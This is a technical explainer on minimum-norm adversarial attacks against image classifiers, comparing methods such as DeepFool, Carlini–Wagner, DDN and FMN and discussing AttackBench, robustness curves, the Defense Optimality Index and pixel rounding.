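DeepFool does badly when its linear estimate is inaccurate over a long distance. On the curved classifier with the gap 1 − x₁ − 4x₂², the gradient at (0, 0.01) is (−1, −0.08), and the estimated boundary is 0.996 away, almost entirely in the direction of the first pixel. The attack jumps to (0.99, 0.09), where the label has changed, and stops about 1.0 from the original, although the minimum distance is 0.484. An unprojected attack with very small steps stops at 0.58, because it recomputes the gradient often and turns toward the second pixel, which affects the gap more as it brightens.

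The DeepFool paper acknowledges that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. In its experiments, the average change that fooled GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage because the sign method used the same ε for every image, set just high enough to fool 90% of them, so most images were changed more than necessary. DeepFool's advantage over the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which also adapts to each image, was mostly speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average relative change was 2.3% for DeepFool and 2.4% for L-BFGS, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50.

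### Carlini–Wagner and the penalty on size

Nothing in the unprojected attack's update keeps the change small. The Carlini–Wagner attack adds the size of the change to the quantity it minimises:

size of δ + c · max(smallest logit gap at x + δ, −κ)

The first term pulls the image back towards the original, the second pushes it towards an error, and the constant c balances them. With κ = 0, the second term stops pushing once the label changes, which suits a search for the smallest perturbation. A larger κ keeps it pushing until the classifier makes the error with more confidence, as in the transfer attacks described earlier.

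The right value of c differs from image to image. Suppose the gap is 1 − 5r after a move of length r in the best direction, and the size term is r². Minimising r² + c · max(1 − 5r, 0) gives r = 2.5c for c below 0.08. At c = 0.04, the attack settles at r = 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and finds no error. At c = 0.08, it reaches the boundary at r = 0.2. If the logits were ten times as large, the required c would be 0.008. With a very large c, the size term has little effect at first, and the attack follows the gradient of the gap much as an unprojected attack would.

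The attacker therefore has to run the attack repeatedly to search for c, which takes a lot of computation. Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, allowed nine rounds of binary search with up to 250 steps each. Later attacks such as ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD instead adjust the balance during a single run.

Carlini and Wagner run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input. They consider an untargeted attack faster but often less accurate. On ImageNet, they made the Inception v3 network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of at most one brightness level.

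### DDN and FMN continue after the first error

An unprojected attack stops at the first misclassified input it finds, although a closer one may exist. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues introduced in 2019, continues searching. It works only in L2 and maintains a radius ε. After each gradient step, it rescales the whole change to length ε, so the gradient determines only the direction of the change. The attack shrinks ε by a small percentage if the image is misclassified and expands it if not.

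Pintor and colleagues' Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack extends this idea to other norms. It shortens the change only when the change is longer than ε, and its loss is the smallest logit gap instead of the cross-entropy. One iteration runs as follows, where G is that gap at the current image and δ is the change so far.

1. Compute G and its gradient.
2. Update the radius. If the image is misclassified, save it if it is the closest error so far, then set ε to (1 − γ)ε or to the best distance found, whichever is smaller. If the image has the correct label but the attack has found an error before, set ε to (1 + γ)ε. If it has found no error yet, set ε to ‖δ‖ plus the estimated distance to the boundary, computed as in DeepFool.
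3. Take a normalised step of length α in the direction that lowers G.
4. Project the image to within ε of the original.
5. Clip the pixels to between 0 and 1.

Suppose FMN has just reached its first error on the curved classifier at (0.46, 0.37), close to where the unprojected attack stopped. At this point, the distance is 0.590 and the gap is −0.008. With γ = 0.05, the radius shrinks to 0.95 × 0.590 = 0.561. The gradient of the gap is (−1, −2.96), so a step of α = 0.1 moves the image to (0.492, 0.465), at a distance of 0.677. Projection multiplies both coordinates by 0.561/0.677, which gives (0.408, 0.385). This image is still misclassified, so the best distance falls to 0.561.

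The table continues the calculation with the same α and γ.

| Iteration | Radius | Image | Logit gap | Closest error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.460, 0.370) | −0.008 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 0.561 | (0.408, 0.385) | −0.001 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.533 | (0.359, 0.393) | 0.022 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.559 | (0.349, 0.437) | −0.114 | 0.559 |
| 4 | 0.531 | (0.306, 0.434) | −0.061 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.505 | (0.269, 0.427) | 0.001 | 0.531 |

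The second iteration shrinks the radius too fast, and the classifier is correct again. The third expands the radius, but the image has moved along the surface to where the gap is lower, so the attack can then shrink the radius further. In the real algorithm, α and γ decrease over the run, so these oscillations get smaller.

Projection also lets FMN take steps that would be too large for an unprojected attack. In L∞ tests, Pintor and colleagues tried initial steps with L2 lengths of 10, 100 and 1,000. No CIFAR-10 image can move more than about 55 in L2, but projection brings the image back to within ε of the original after each step.

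### FAB and Brendel–Bethge work along the boundary

An attack that has found one point on the decision boundary can use the slope there to look for a closer one. At (0.46, 0.37) on the curved classifier, the linear approximation to the boundary is x₁ + 2.96x₂ = 1.548. The point on this line closest to the original input is (0.159, 0.469), which is 0.495 away. The classifier gets this point wrong too, so one calculation has reduced the distance from 0.590 to within about 2% of the minimum.

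A jump this long would often fail on a neural network, where the boundary may bend away from its linear approximation. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), Croce and Hein's attack, takes a shorter step. Like DeepFool, it approximates the boundary with each class and picks the nearest. It then finds the points on that approximation nearest the current image and nearest the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two. Pintor and colleagues, following Croce and Hein's advice, capped the weight on the point nearest the original at 0.05 or 0.1, so the image moves back toward the original gradually.

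Brendel, Bethge and three colleagues published another attack of this kind in 2019. It starts from an image that the classifier labels differently from the original, often a picture of something else. A ten-step binary search between that picture and the original finds the boundary. Each later step solves a small optimisation problem to get as close as possible to the original while staying on the approximated boundary and within a short distance of the current image. The unprojected attack starts on the correctly classified side and stops at the boundary, whereas this one starts on the misclassified side and uses almost all its steps to reduce the distance to the original.

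The Brendel–Bethge attack and FAB both need more computation per step than FMN. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model in L∞, one pass took 25 milliseconds for FMN, 61 for the Brendel–Bethge attack and 85 for FAB. FAB also calculates a distance for every class, which becomes a burden with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Pintor and colleagues compared all five attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points, and kept the shortest distance. The table gives the median L2 distance.

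| Model | FAB | Carlini–Wagner | Brendel–Bethge | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 1.36 | 4.22 | 1.34 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, trained for verification | 2.97 | – | 1.61 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

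The dash probably means the attack failed on at least half the images, which makes the median infinite. On the ordinary network, the choice of attack changes the median by only 6%. On the network trained for verification, FAB's median is nearly four times DDN's, even after several runs per image. When each attack had to use the same settings for all images, the medians on that network rose to 16.30 for FAB and 1.15 for DDN. The median from an attack designed to find the smallest perturbation can therefore be far from the minimum.

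### AttackBench

FMN did well in its own developers' comparison, as new attacks usually do. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to test attacks on equal terms. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attack developers' own code. Each implementation may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which allows a typical attack 1,000 steps.

The benchmark enforces the cap on passes without changing the attacks' code. Once an attack has used up its passes, the benchmark feeds it correct labels and zero gradients, so further steps achieve nothing. It also keeps the closest misclassified image found during the run, even if the attack would have returned a worse one.

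AttackBench scores an attack by comparing its robustness curve with the best curve that the whole pool can produce, which uses the shortest distance that any attack found for each image. The score, called optimality, is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the pool's curve up to ε₀. If the classifier gets every unaltered image right, each area is the mean distance, counting any distance above ε₀ as ε₀.

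Suppose the pool's shortest distances for four images are 1, 2, 3 and 4 levels, with a mean of 2.5. An attack that returns 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a mean of 2.75 after the 8 is capped at 4, so it scores (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83%. It would have scored the same if it had failed on the fourth image.

An attack can score highly despite large relative errors, because ε₀ depends on the most robust image. If the pool's distances are 1, 1, 1 and 20, an attack that returns 2, 2, 2 and 20 doubles three of the four distances but still scores 95%.

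The next table shows average scores on CIFAR-10. AttackBench used five models, including one with the k-WTA defence. This defence makes the loss jagged, so its gradients are misleading. The averages without k-WTA, and some of the averages for all five models, were calculated from the scores that Cinà and colleagues list for each model. "Repeated steps" refers to the method of Kurakin and colleagues, with projection.

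| Attack | L2, all models | L2, without k-WTA | L∞, all models | L∞, without k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | 95.3% | – | – |
| Auto-PGD | 92.9% | 92.9% | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| FMN | 90.8% | 93.2% | 90.4% | 92.7% |
| Repeated steps | 88.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 81.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 58.4% |
| FAB | 75.4% | 94.0% | 78.3% | 97.8% |
| DeepFool | 40.6% | 50.5% | 46.8% | 58.3% |

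In L∞, a version of Auto-PGD that targets several classes in turn did marginally better than the ordinary version, with 97.6%. On ImageNet, DDN scored highest in L2 with 98.6%, and targeted Auto-PGD scored highest in L∞ with 99.2%. Repeated steps came close, with 97.3% in L2 and 98.0% in L∞. Elaborate attacks thus often do only slightly better than simple ones, provided the simple ones search over budgets.

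FAB would be among the best attacks if not for k-WTA, on which it and DeepFool both score about 1%, probably because both use the slope at a single point to calculate how far to move. In the earlier jagged example, with the gap 1 − 5u + 0.05 · sin(400u), the slope at u = 0 is 15. DeepFool would therefore estimate that the nearest error is 1/15 ≈ 0.067 away in the backward direction, when it is actually 0.197 away in the forward direction. In L2, DeepFool found an error on every k-WTA image and FAB on 98%, so neither would have looked faulty in a test that only counted successes.

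DeepFool scores low on the other models for a different reason. Like the unprojected attack, it stops at the first error and doesn't look for a smaller perturbation. But it is fast. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model in L2, it took 21 seconds to score 67%, while DDN took 262 seconds to score 98%.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its size does not affect the length of a step. None of the attacks ranked first keeps its step size fixed. Momentum is less common among the leaders. An unprojected attack with sign steps or normalised steps also prevents the gradient's size from affecting step length, but it keeps its step size fixed.

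AttackBench doesn't include an unprojected attack. Its scores for PGD and for repeated steps come from projected runs at ten different budgets. A projected run can slide along the surface of the ball and find closer errors, so these scores aren't evidence that a single unprojected run comes within a few per cent of the best known distance.

### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library sometimes matters more than the choice of attack. The table shows the L2 scores of four PGD implementations on the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

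| Library | Optimality |
|---|---|
| Torchattacks | 94.9% |
| ART | 93.3% |
| Foolbox | 86.4% |
| Adversarial Library | 29.4% |

Adversarial Library's versions of DDN and Auto-PGD are among the best, so the library is not generally weak. AttackBench ran each implementation with its default settings, so the differences may come from settings as well as code.

On CIFAR-10 in L1, the developers' version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and the ART version 25.6%. ART makes five random starts by default where the original makes one, and the extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the search reached the smaller budgets. Some versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner use two backward passes per step where one would do, because they compute the gradients of two logits separately instead of the gradient of their difference.

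Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors and describe three:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless it finds a misclassified starting point for every image.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks fails on a batch if one of the labels equals the number of classes.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes during projection in the L0 norm, which counts how many values have changed.

The Brendel–Bethge attack had some of the lowest scores in the benchmark, 30.9% in L2 and 32% in L∞, but these scores are weak evidence of how well the method works. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in L2, the Foolbox version used an average of 646 forward passes but only two backward passes. It was counted as successful on 8.6% of the images, hardly more than the 7.6% that the model gets wrong without an attack. It evidently used its forward passes to look for a misclassified starting point and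 almost never found one. When Pintor and colleagues supplied starting images from other classes, the attack was among the best in their tests.

Some of the scores for individual models also look wrong. Auto-PGD in Torchattacks made a single forward pass on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model in L2 and computed no gradients, so it can't have found any new errors. It should score zero under the formula, but its listed score is 66.2%. The problem seems to affect attacks that rarely succeed, and the leading attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

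### Combining attacks

No attack in AttackBench scored 100% on average, so each one sometimes misses a closer error that another attack finds. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues combine minimum-norm attacks that share a limited number of passes.

They first strengthen the pool with APGDmin, a version of Auto-PGD that searches for a short distance in one run. It sets the first radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, then, like FMN, shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size grows and shrinks with the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack halves its step size and resumes from the closest error so far.

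They ran each attack from the original image, from five random starts, and towards each of the nine most probable wrong classes. A greedy procedure then set the number of passes for each run. Starting from zero passes, it repeatedly made whichever addition raised the average optimality most per extra pass, until the total reached a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The average optimality on the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, so the choice was not tailored to the first group.

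In L∞, versions of APGDmin received 7,500 of the 12,000 passes. In L2, about half went to PDGD and a quarter to ALMA. DDN received none, although it was available and had come first in AttackBench. Even a strong attack adds little to a combination if the other attacks already find the same nearby errors.

The baseline was AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of four attacks, on the 13 held-out models. The first two columns of results cover the whole robustness curve, and the last two cover the usual single budget. For L1, that budget was 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet.

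| Norm | Mean optimality, AutoAttack | Mean optimality, 12,000-pass combination | Models where the combination is at least as strong at the single budget | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower with the combination |
| L2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower with the combination |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher with the combination |

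Over the whole curve, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models in L1, 12 in L2 and 10 in L∞. These scores are biased in its favour, because the best known distances come from the same pool of attacks as the combination. The benchmark curve omits any closer error that AutoAttack finds. AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at only one budget per run, so Scionis, Melis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. This approximation could easily account for differences of a few tenths of a point.

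The results at a single budget do not depend on the pool. They confirm the advantage in L2, where the largest gap was on an ImageNet model whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. In L∞, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the budget where most researchers use it. It also needs fewer passes there, averaging at most 6,691 per image on any held-out model. But those passes give only one point on the curve, whereas the combination gives a distance for every image.

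### The best attack in the pool may still miss the minimum

An optimality of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better, not that the attack found the true minimum. Adding a better attack would lower the other attacks' scores, even though the distances they found would stay the same.

Pintor and colleagues point out that most attacks are small variations on the same technique and tend to fail on the same defences, so a large pool of attacks is less of a safeguard than it appears. The 102 implementations in AttackBench cover only 20 attacks, all of which use gradients. The close agreement with exact minima described earlier was on small networks, and no comparable figure exists for large defended ones.

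The cap on passes also excludes some attacks that work. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues used to break k-WTA needs more passes for one step than AttackBench allows for an entire run, so the benchmark's best known distances for k-WTA may be far too large. *Adversarial Frontiers* warns that its pool of attacks is unsuitable for defences that mask gradients and suggests adding attacks that do not need gradients.

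### When an unprojected attack is enough

A claim that a classifier withstands every change of up to 8 brightness levels is false if an unprojected attack finds an error at 6. A stronger attack might find an error at 4, but the conclusion would be the same. An undefended classifier often errs after a few steps, so this check takes seconds. If the attack finds its first error at 12 levels, the claim could still be true or false, and testing it further requires a stronger attack.

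The unprojected attack is also a useful first test of an evaluation. If it fails on many images despite a high step cap, the gradients or the code need checking before anyone runs a combination of attacks that takes thousands of passes.

A misclassified image found by an unprojected attack can also be the starting point for an attack that finds smaller perturbations. The Brendel–Bethge attack must start from a misclassified image, and FMN can optionally do so. In that case, FMN first runs a ten-step binary search between that image and the original, then continues from the closest misclassified point on that line.

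Saving computation is a weak reason to stop at the first error when the goal is to measure distance. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model in L2, Pintor and colleagues found that DDN needed 13 forward passes, and FMN 28, to come within 10% of the distance each reached after 1,000. An unprojected attack with short steps can easily use as many passes. Foolbox and Adversarial Library include DDN and FMN, so anyone who can run PGD from these libraries can also run these two attacks on the same images and keep the shortest distance found for each image.

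## From individual sizes to a statement about a model

An attack on a test set returns one distance per image. Describing the model as a whole requires combining these distances, and the result can depend heavily on the method used.

### The robustness curve and its area

The robustness curve starts at the clean accuracy and drops by one image's share each time ε reaches another image's minimum distortion. So, as Carlini and colleagues point out, sorting these distortions and sweeping a threshold through them gives the whole curve without further attacks.

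For example, five images might have minimum distortions of 0, 2, 3, 5 and 10 brightness levels. The first is 0 because the classifier gets that image wrong without an attack.

| Budget, in levels | Robust accuracy | Area under this part of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 2 to 3 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 3 to 5 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 5 to 10 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 10 and above | 0% | 0 |

The areas add up to 4.0, which is also the mean of the five distances. To see why the two always agree, draw the curve for a single image with minimum distortion m. Its height is 1 while ε is below m and 0 from there on, so the area under it is a rectangle of height 1 and width m. The curve R(ε) for n images is the average of n such curves, and its area is the average of their areas:

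∫ R(ε) dε = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ 1[mᵢ > ε] dε = (1/n) Σᵢ mᵢ

The integrals run from zero to infinity, and 1[mᵢ > ε] equals 1 if mᵢ > ε and 0 otherwise. An image the classifier already gets wrong adds nothing to the sum but still counts in n.

Many papers leave such images out. *Walking on the Edge* (2019), which introduced a fast minimum-norm attack, averages only over images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. In the example, leaving out the images misclassified before the attack raises the mean from 4 to 5, which is the area divided by the clean accuracy of 0.8. A model can therefore have a high mean of this kind even if it misclassifies many unaltered images.

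Measured sizes can be too large but never too small, so the measured robust accuracy curve can only lie on or above the true one. The area between the two curves equals the average excess. If every measured size is 10% too large, the measured curve is the true curve stretched sideways by 10%, and the robust accuracy measured at 8 levels is the true value at about 7.3 levels. The resulting error is the fraction of images whose true distances lie between 7.3 and 8 levels, which is small if the curve is flat there.

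Because a measured curve can only be too high, *Adversarial Frontiers* suggests a way to save computation. Suppose a developer has measured an established model with 12,000 passes per image and a new model with only 4,000. If the new model's curve is already lower, extending the same run can only lower it further, so the developer can reject the new model without the longer run. This doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because its true curve may also lie well below its measured one. Proof would require a certified lower bound for the established model.

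### When curves cross

Suppose model A errs at an L2 distance of 0.4 on every image, while model B errs at 0.1 on half the images and at 1.0 on the other half.

| L2 budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

B has the higher mean distance, 0.55 against 0.40. But A is the better choice for someone who expects changes of up to 0.3, because it keeps every label while B loses half of them. A leads by 50 percentage points at budgets from 0.1 to 0.4, and B leads by the same margin from 0.4 to 1.0. The second range is twice as wide, so B has the larger area.

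The median doesn't resolve this either. If B erred at 0.1 on 51% of the images, its median would be 0.1, but if it did so on only 49%, the median would be 1.0, so a small change in the test set could change the median tenfold.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting the curve instead of robust accuracy at one budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then proved that the ranking of two classifiers can switch any number of times as the budget grows. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there is a dataset with two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second.

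They also measured five small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and reported error rates, which the table converts to robust accuracy. "Margin training" adds a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| For verification | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin and adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
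| Margin, for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four defended networks, the adversarially trained one ranks first at a budget of one level and last at a budget of eight. Testing at only one of these budgets would not have shown this change in rank. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 had used a single budget.

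Larger models also change rank as the budget changes. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranks 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. In L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models move by at least five places, and in L∞ on ImageNet, all ten move by at least two.

Some of these changes in rank are between models that nearly tie. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%. With 1,000 test images per model, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so their order means little. At very small budgets, the ranking is close to a ranking by clean accuracy. But a comparison with the models' average distances shows that other reversals are far too large to be chance.

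### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis, Melis and colleagues propose a score that does not depend on a chosen budget. They start by attacking every model with their 12,000-pass combination of minimum-norm attacks. For each image, they keep the largest distance that any model achieved. These distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one, and they call its curve the defense frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index is

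area under the model's curve / area under the defense frontier

Both areas extend to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. No model has a distance larger than that, so neither area is cut off, and each equals a mean distance with clean errors counted as zero. The index is therefore the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's. All models share the same denominator, so the index ranks them in the same order as their mean distances.

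It has the same weakness that the mean had in the comparison of A and B. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models in L2, each named after its first developer.

| Model | Trained against | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | L2 | 77.1% | 82.0% |
| Sehwag | L2 | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Wang | L∞ | 70.3% | 59.5% |
| Jiang | L1 | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L∞ | 58.9% | 60.4% |

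Jiang's model is eight points less accurate than Wang's at the usual budget but scores 14 points higher on the index, so its advantage must come from larger budgets. Wang's is still the better choice for a user who faces changes of up to 0.5.

The index also depends on which models are in the pool. If the pool holds only A and B, the frontier distance is 0.4 on half the images and 1.0 on the rest, with a mean of 0.7, so A scores 57% and B scores 79%. Adding a model that errs at 2.0 on every image lowers these scores to 20% and 28%, although neither A nor B has changed. Their order stays the same because both scores have the same denominator. Scionis, Melis and colleagues have released a fixed pool so that later results are comparable, but a score of 79% still can't be interpreted without the list of models and attacks used to compute it.

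The index also involves a somewhat arbitrary judgement about which budgets matter, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest distance in the pool. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that users cannot tell from the area where on the curve a model is robust, and advises them to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

A separate index is necessary for each norm because models can rank differently under different norms. The CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and colleagues ranks first in L∞ and sixteenth in L2, while Jiang's ranks third in L2 and sixteenth in L∞. Even two linear classifiers can change order when the norm changes. Risse and colleagues prove that for one linear classifier with two classes, the L2 curve is the L∞ curve stretched horizontally by a constant factor. In the two-pixel example with weights 3 and 4, that factor is 7/5. A classifier with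 different weights can have a different factor, so the two classifiers' curves may cross in L2 but not in L∞.

### A stated budget or a distance

The case for a fixed budget is strongest when the budget describes what an attacker can do. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attacker is only allowed to raise the counts. The budget limits how many keywords the attacker can add.

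Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough to get it past a linear classifier at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. The number of added keywords has a practical meaning that a brightness change of 8/255 lacks.

Biggio and colleagues also argue that an attacker should use the whole budget to reach a confident error rather than stop at the first error, because a defender can catch a file that only just crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly. On the two-pixel linear classifier, the unprojected attack stops at a logit gap of −0.05, so a defender who accepts the wrong label only when the gap is below −0.1 would defeat it. After ten steps the gap is −1, and the same defence fails.

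The distance to the first error is thus a poor guide to how much an attacker would change in practice. A fixed-budget attack is more relevant to a claim about security. Carlini and colleagues add that the norm and budget should suit the task. Altered malware, for example, must keep working but may not need to resemble the original program.

For images, however, the usual budgets have little justification. Risse and colleagues searched the literature for reasons behind the standard values and found none. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) argue that a single threshold is hard to defend because people differ in which changes they notice, so they use two. They call an image "attackable" if its smallest perturbation is below 0.05 and "robust" if it is above 0.39, and leave images in between unlabeled. Sorting images this way requires measuring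 a distance for each one.

Distances also show how large a change must be before a model starts to fail. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained against L∞ changes of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and both curves bend at about 0.1. The researchers suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundaries just past the budget used in the test. The networks would then score well at 0.1 but have little protection against larger changes, which a test at 0.1 alone would not reveal.

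If the curve levels off above zero at large budgets, the attack is failing. Cinà and colleagues note that this failure can't be detected from the success rate at one budget or from the median.

The two approaches can be combined. Biggio and colleagues ran their fixed-budget attack at limits from 0 to 50 added keywords and plotted the share of malicious files that evaded detection. A developer with a specific threat in mind can read the value at the limit that matches it, and anyone who doubts that limit can look at the values on either side. When no specific threat sets the limit for an image classifier, a curve is more useful than any single number from it.

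### Changes large enough to alter the true class

A distance is meaningful only if the altered image still belongs to its original class. If the attack has turned a picture of a cat into a recognisable dog, a classifier that switches to "dog" is right.

Measuring the distances between real images of different classes is one way to see when this becomes a concern. The table gives the smallest such distances that Risse and colleagues found, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

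| Dataset | Smallest L2 distance between classes | Smallest L∞ distance | Half the L∞ distance, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.03 | 0.88 | 112 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.61 | 0.27 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.07 | 9 |

They place the limit on robustness at the full distance, where one image can turn into the other, but half the distance is enough to cause a conflict. The classifier gives the image halfway between the two a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the originals. At least one of the two closest traffic signs therefore has a minimum distortion of nine levels or less under any classifier. This limit applies only to the closest pairs, and most images are farther from other classes.

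People stop recognising an image's class well before the image has changed enough to become another one from the dataset. Carlini and colleagues say that L∞ noise of 0.2, or 51 levels, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so a measured size of 60 levels on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the classifier does anything useful at that distance.

The problem already appears within the usual CIFAR-10 budget when the attacked model is strong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people misclassified about 10% of the images from L∞ attacks on a leading robust model. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of 2,629 attacked images were invalid. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake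 as the model.

These images came from attacks that used the whole budget to raise the loss. An attack that stops at the first error would change many of them less, so fewer might be invalid. But when an unprojected attack finds no error within the budget, it continues past it, and those changes are larger than any in the study.

A large distance can even indicate a fault. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers altered 100 MNIST digits slightly so that people would see a different digit while the model's label stayed the same. They then tested models on the images that human judges said had changed class. A model trained to resist changes to a few pixels matched the judges' labels on 38% of these images, compared with 54% for a baseline model. In a study with 40 judges, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity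 to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also found that the models that best resisted ordinary attacks matched people's labels less often once the true class had changed.

A classifier that labels every image "cat" can never be pushed into an error on a cat. On a balanced test set with ten classes, its minimum distortion is zero for 90% of the images and infinite for the rest, so its mean is infinite. The problem is obvious from its clean accuracy of 10%. A less extreme model can also have larger distances because it ignores differences that people consider important, and clean accuracy may not show this. The simplest safeguard is to look at the altered images, starting with those that moved farthest.

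### Images that barely cross the boundary

When the distance is very small, saving the altered image can restore the correct label. The attack works with fractional pixel values, but most image files store whole brightness levels, so saving rounds each value to the nearest level.

Rounding to whole pixel levels can undo an error, as the two-pixel linear classifier shows. The input (0.4, 0.2) corresponds to pixel levels of 102 and 51, and the nearest error in L∞ is 36.4 levels away, at about (65.6, 14.6). Rounding that point gives (66, 15), where the logit gap is 0.012 and the classifier is correct again. The smallest whole-level change that causes an error is 37, which gives (65, 14) and a logit gap of −0.016.

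Saving an image file rounds the pixel values, which restores the original image exactly if no pixel has changed by as much as half a level. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, changes of just under half a level in every pixel add up to an L2 distance of 0.76, so a perturbation a quarter the size of the usual budget of 3 can disappear when the file is saved. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives 0.11.

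*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) tested how often this happens. The researchers ran 20 published tools, mostly with one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes, and counted successes before and after converting the results to whole levels.

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sign steps | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
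| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 100% | 10% |

The table does not compare the attacks fairly, because they were run against different networks and only some were targeted. The pattern still makes sense, because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for images just past the boundary, while the repeated sign steps moved each pixel by whole levels, so there was nothing to round.

A minimum-norm attack can survive rounding if the attacker accounts for it. Carlini and Wagner round their images and then, where necessary, change one pixel at a time until the classifier errs again. They say that this repair never failed, and they count only rounded images as successes. The 10% in the table probably comes from runs without the repair.

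The timing of the rounding also affects the measured distance. The attack in *Walking on the Edge* fooled an ImageNet classifier on every image with 100 gradient computations, but rounding only at the end gave an average L2 distance of 1.43. Rounding after each step reduced this to 0.32, because later steps could compensate for the rounding. Adjusting the step lengths to allow for rounding reduced it further to 0.28. Two papers can thus report distances that differ by a factor of five for the same attack on the same network, depending on how they round.

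An unprojected attack avoids the problem if it starts from an ordinary image file and takes sign steps of one whole level. Normalised steps and bisection produce fractional values, so the attacker should round the final image, classify it again and measure the rounded image's distance from the original. If the classifier now labels it correctly, the last misclassified image before bisection may still be misclassified after rounding.

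A barely misclassified image may also fail to transfer to another classifier. Suppose a second linear classifier has the gap 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.9 instead of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1. The unprojected attack on the original classifier stops at (0.25, 0.05), where the second classifier has a gap of 0.05 and is still correct. One more step, to (0.20, 0), makes both classifiers err.

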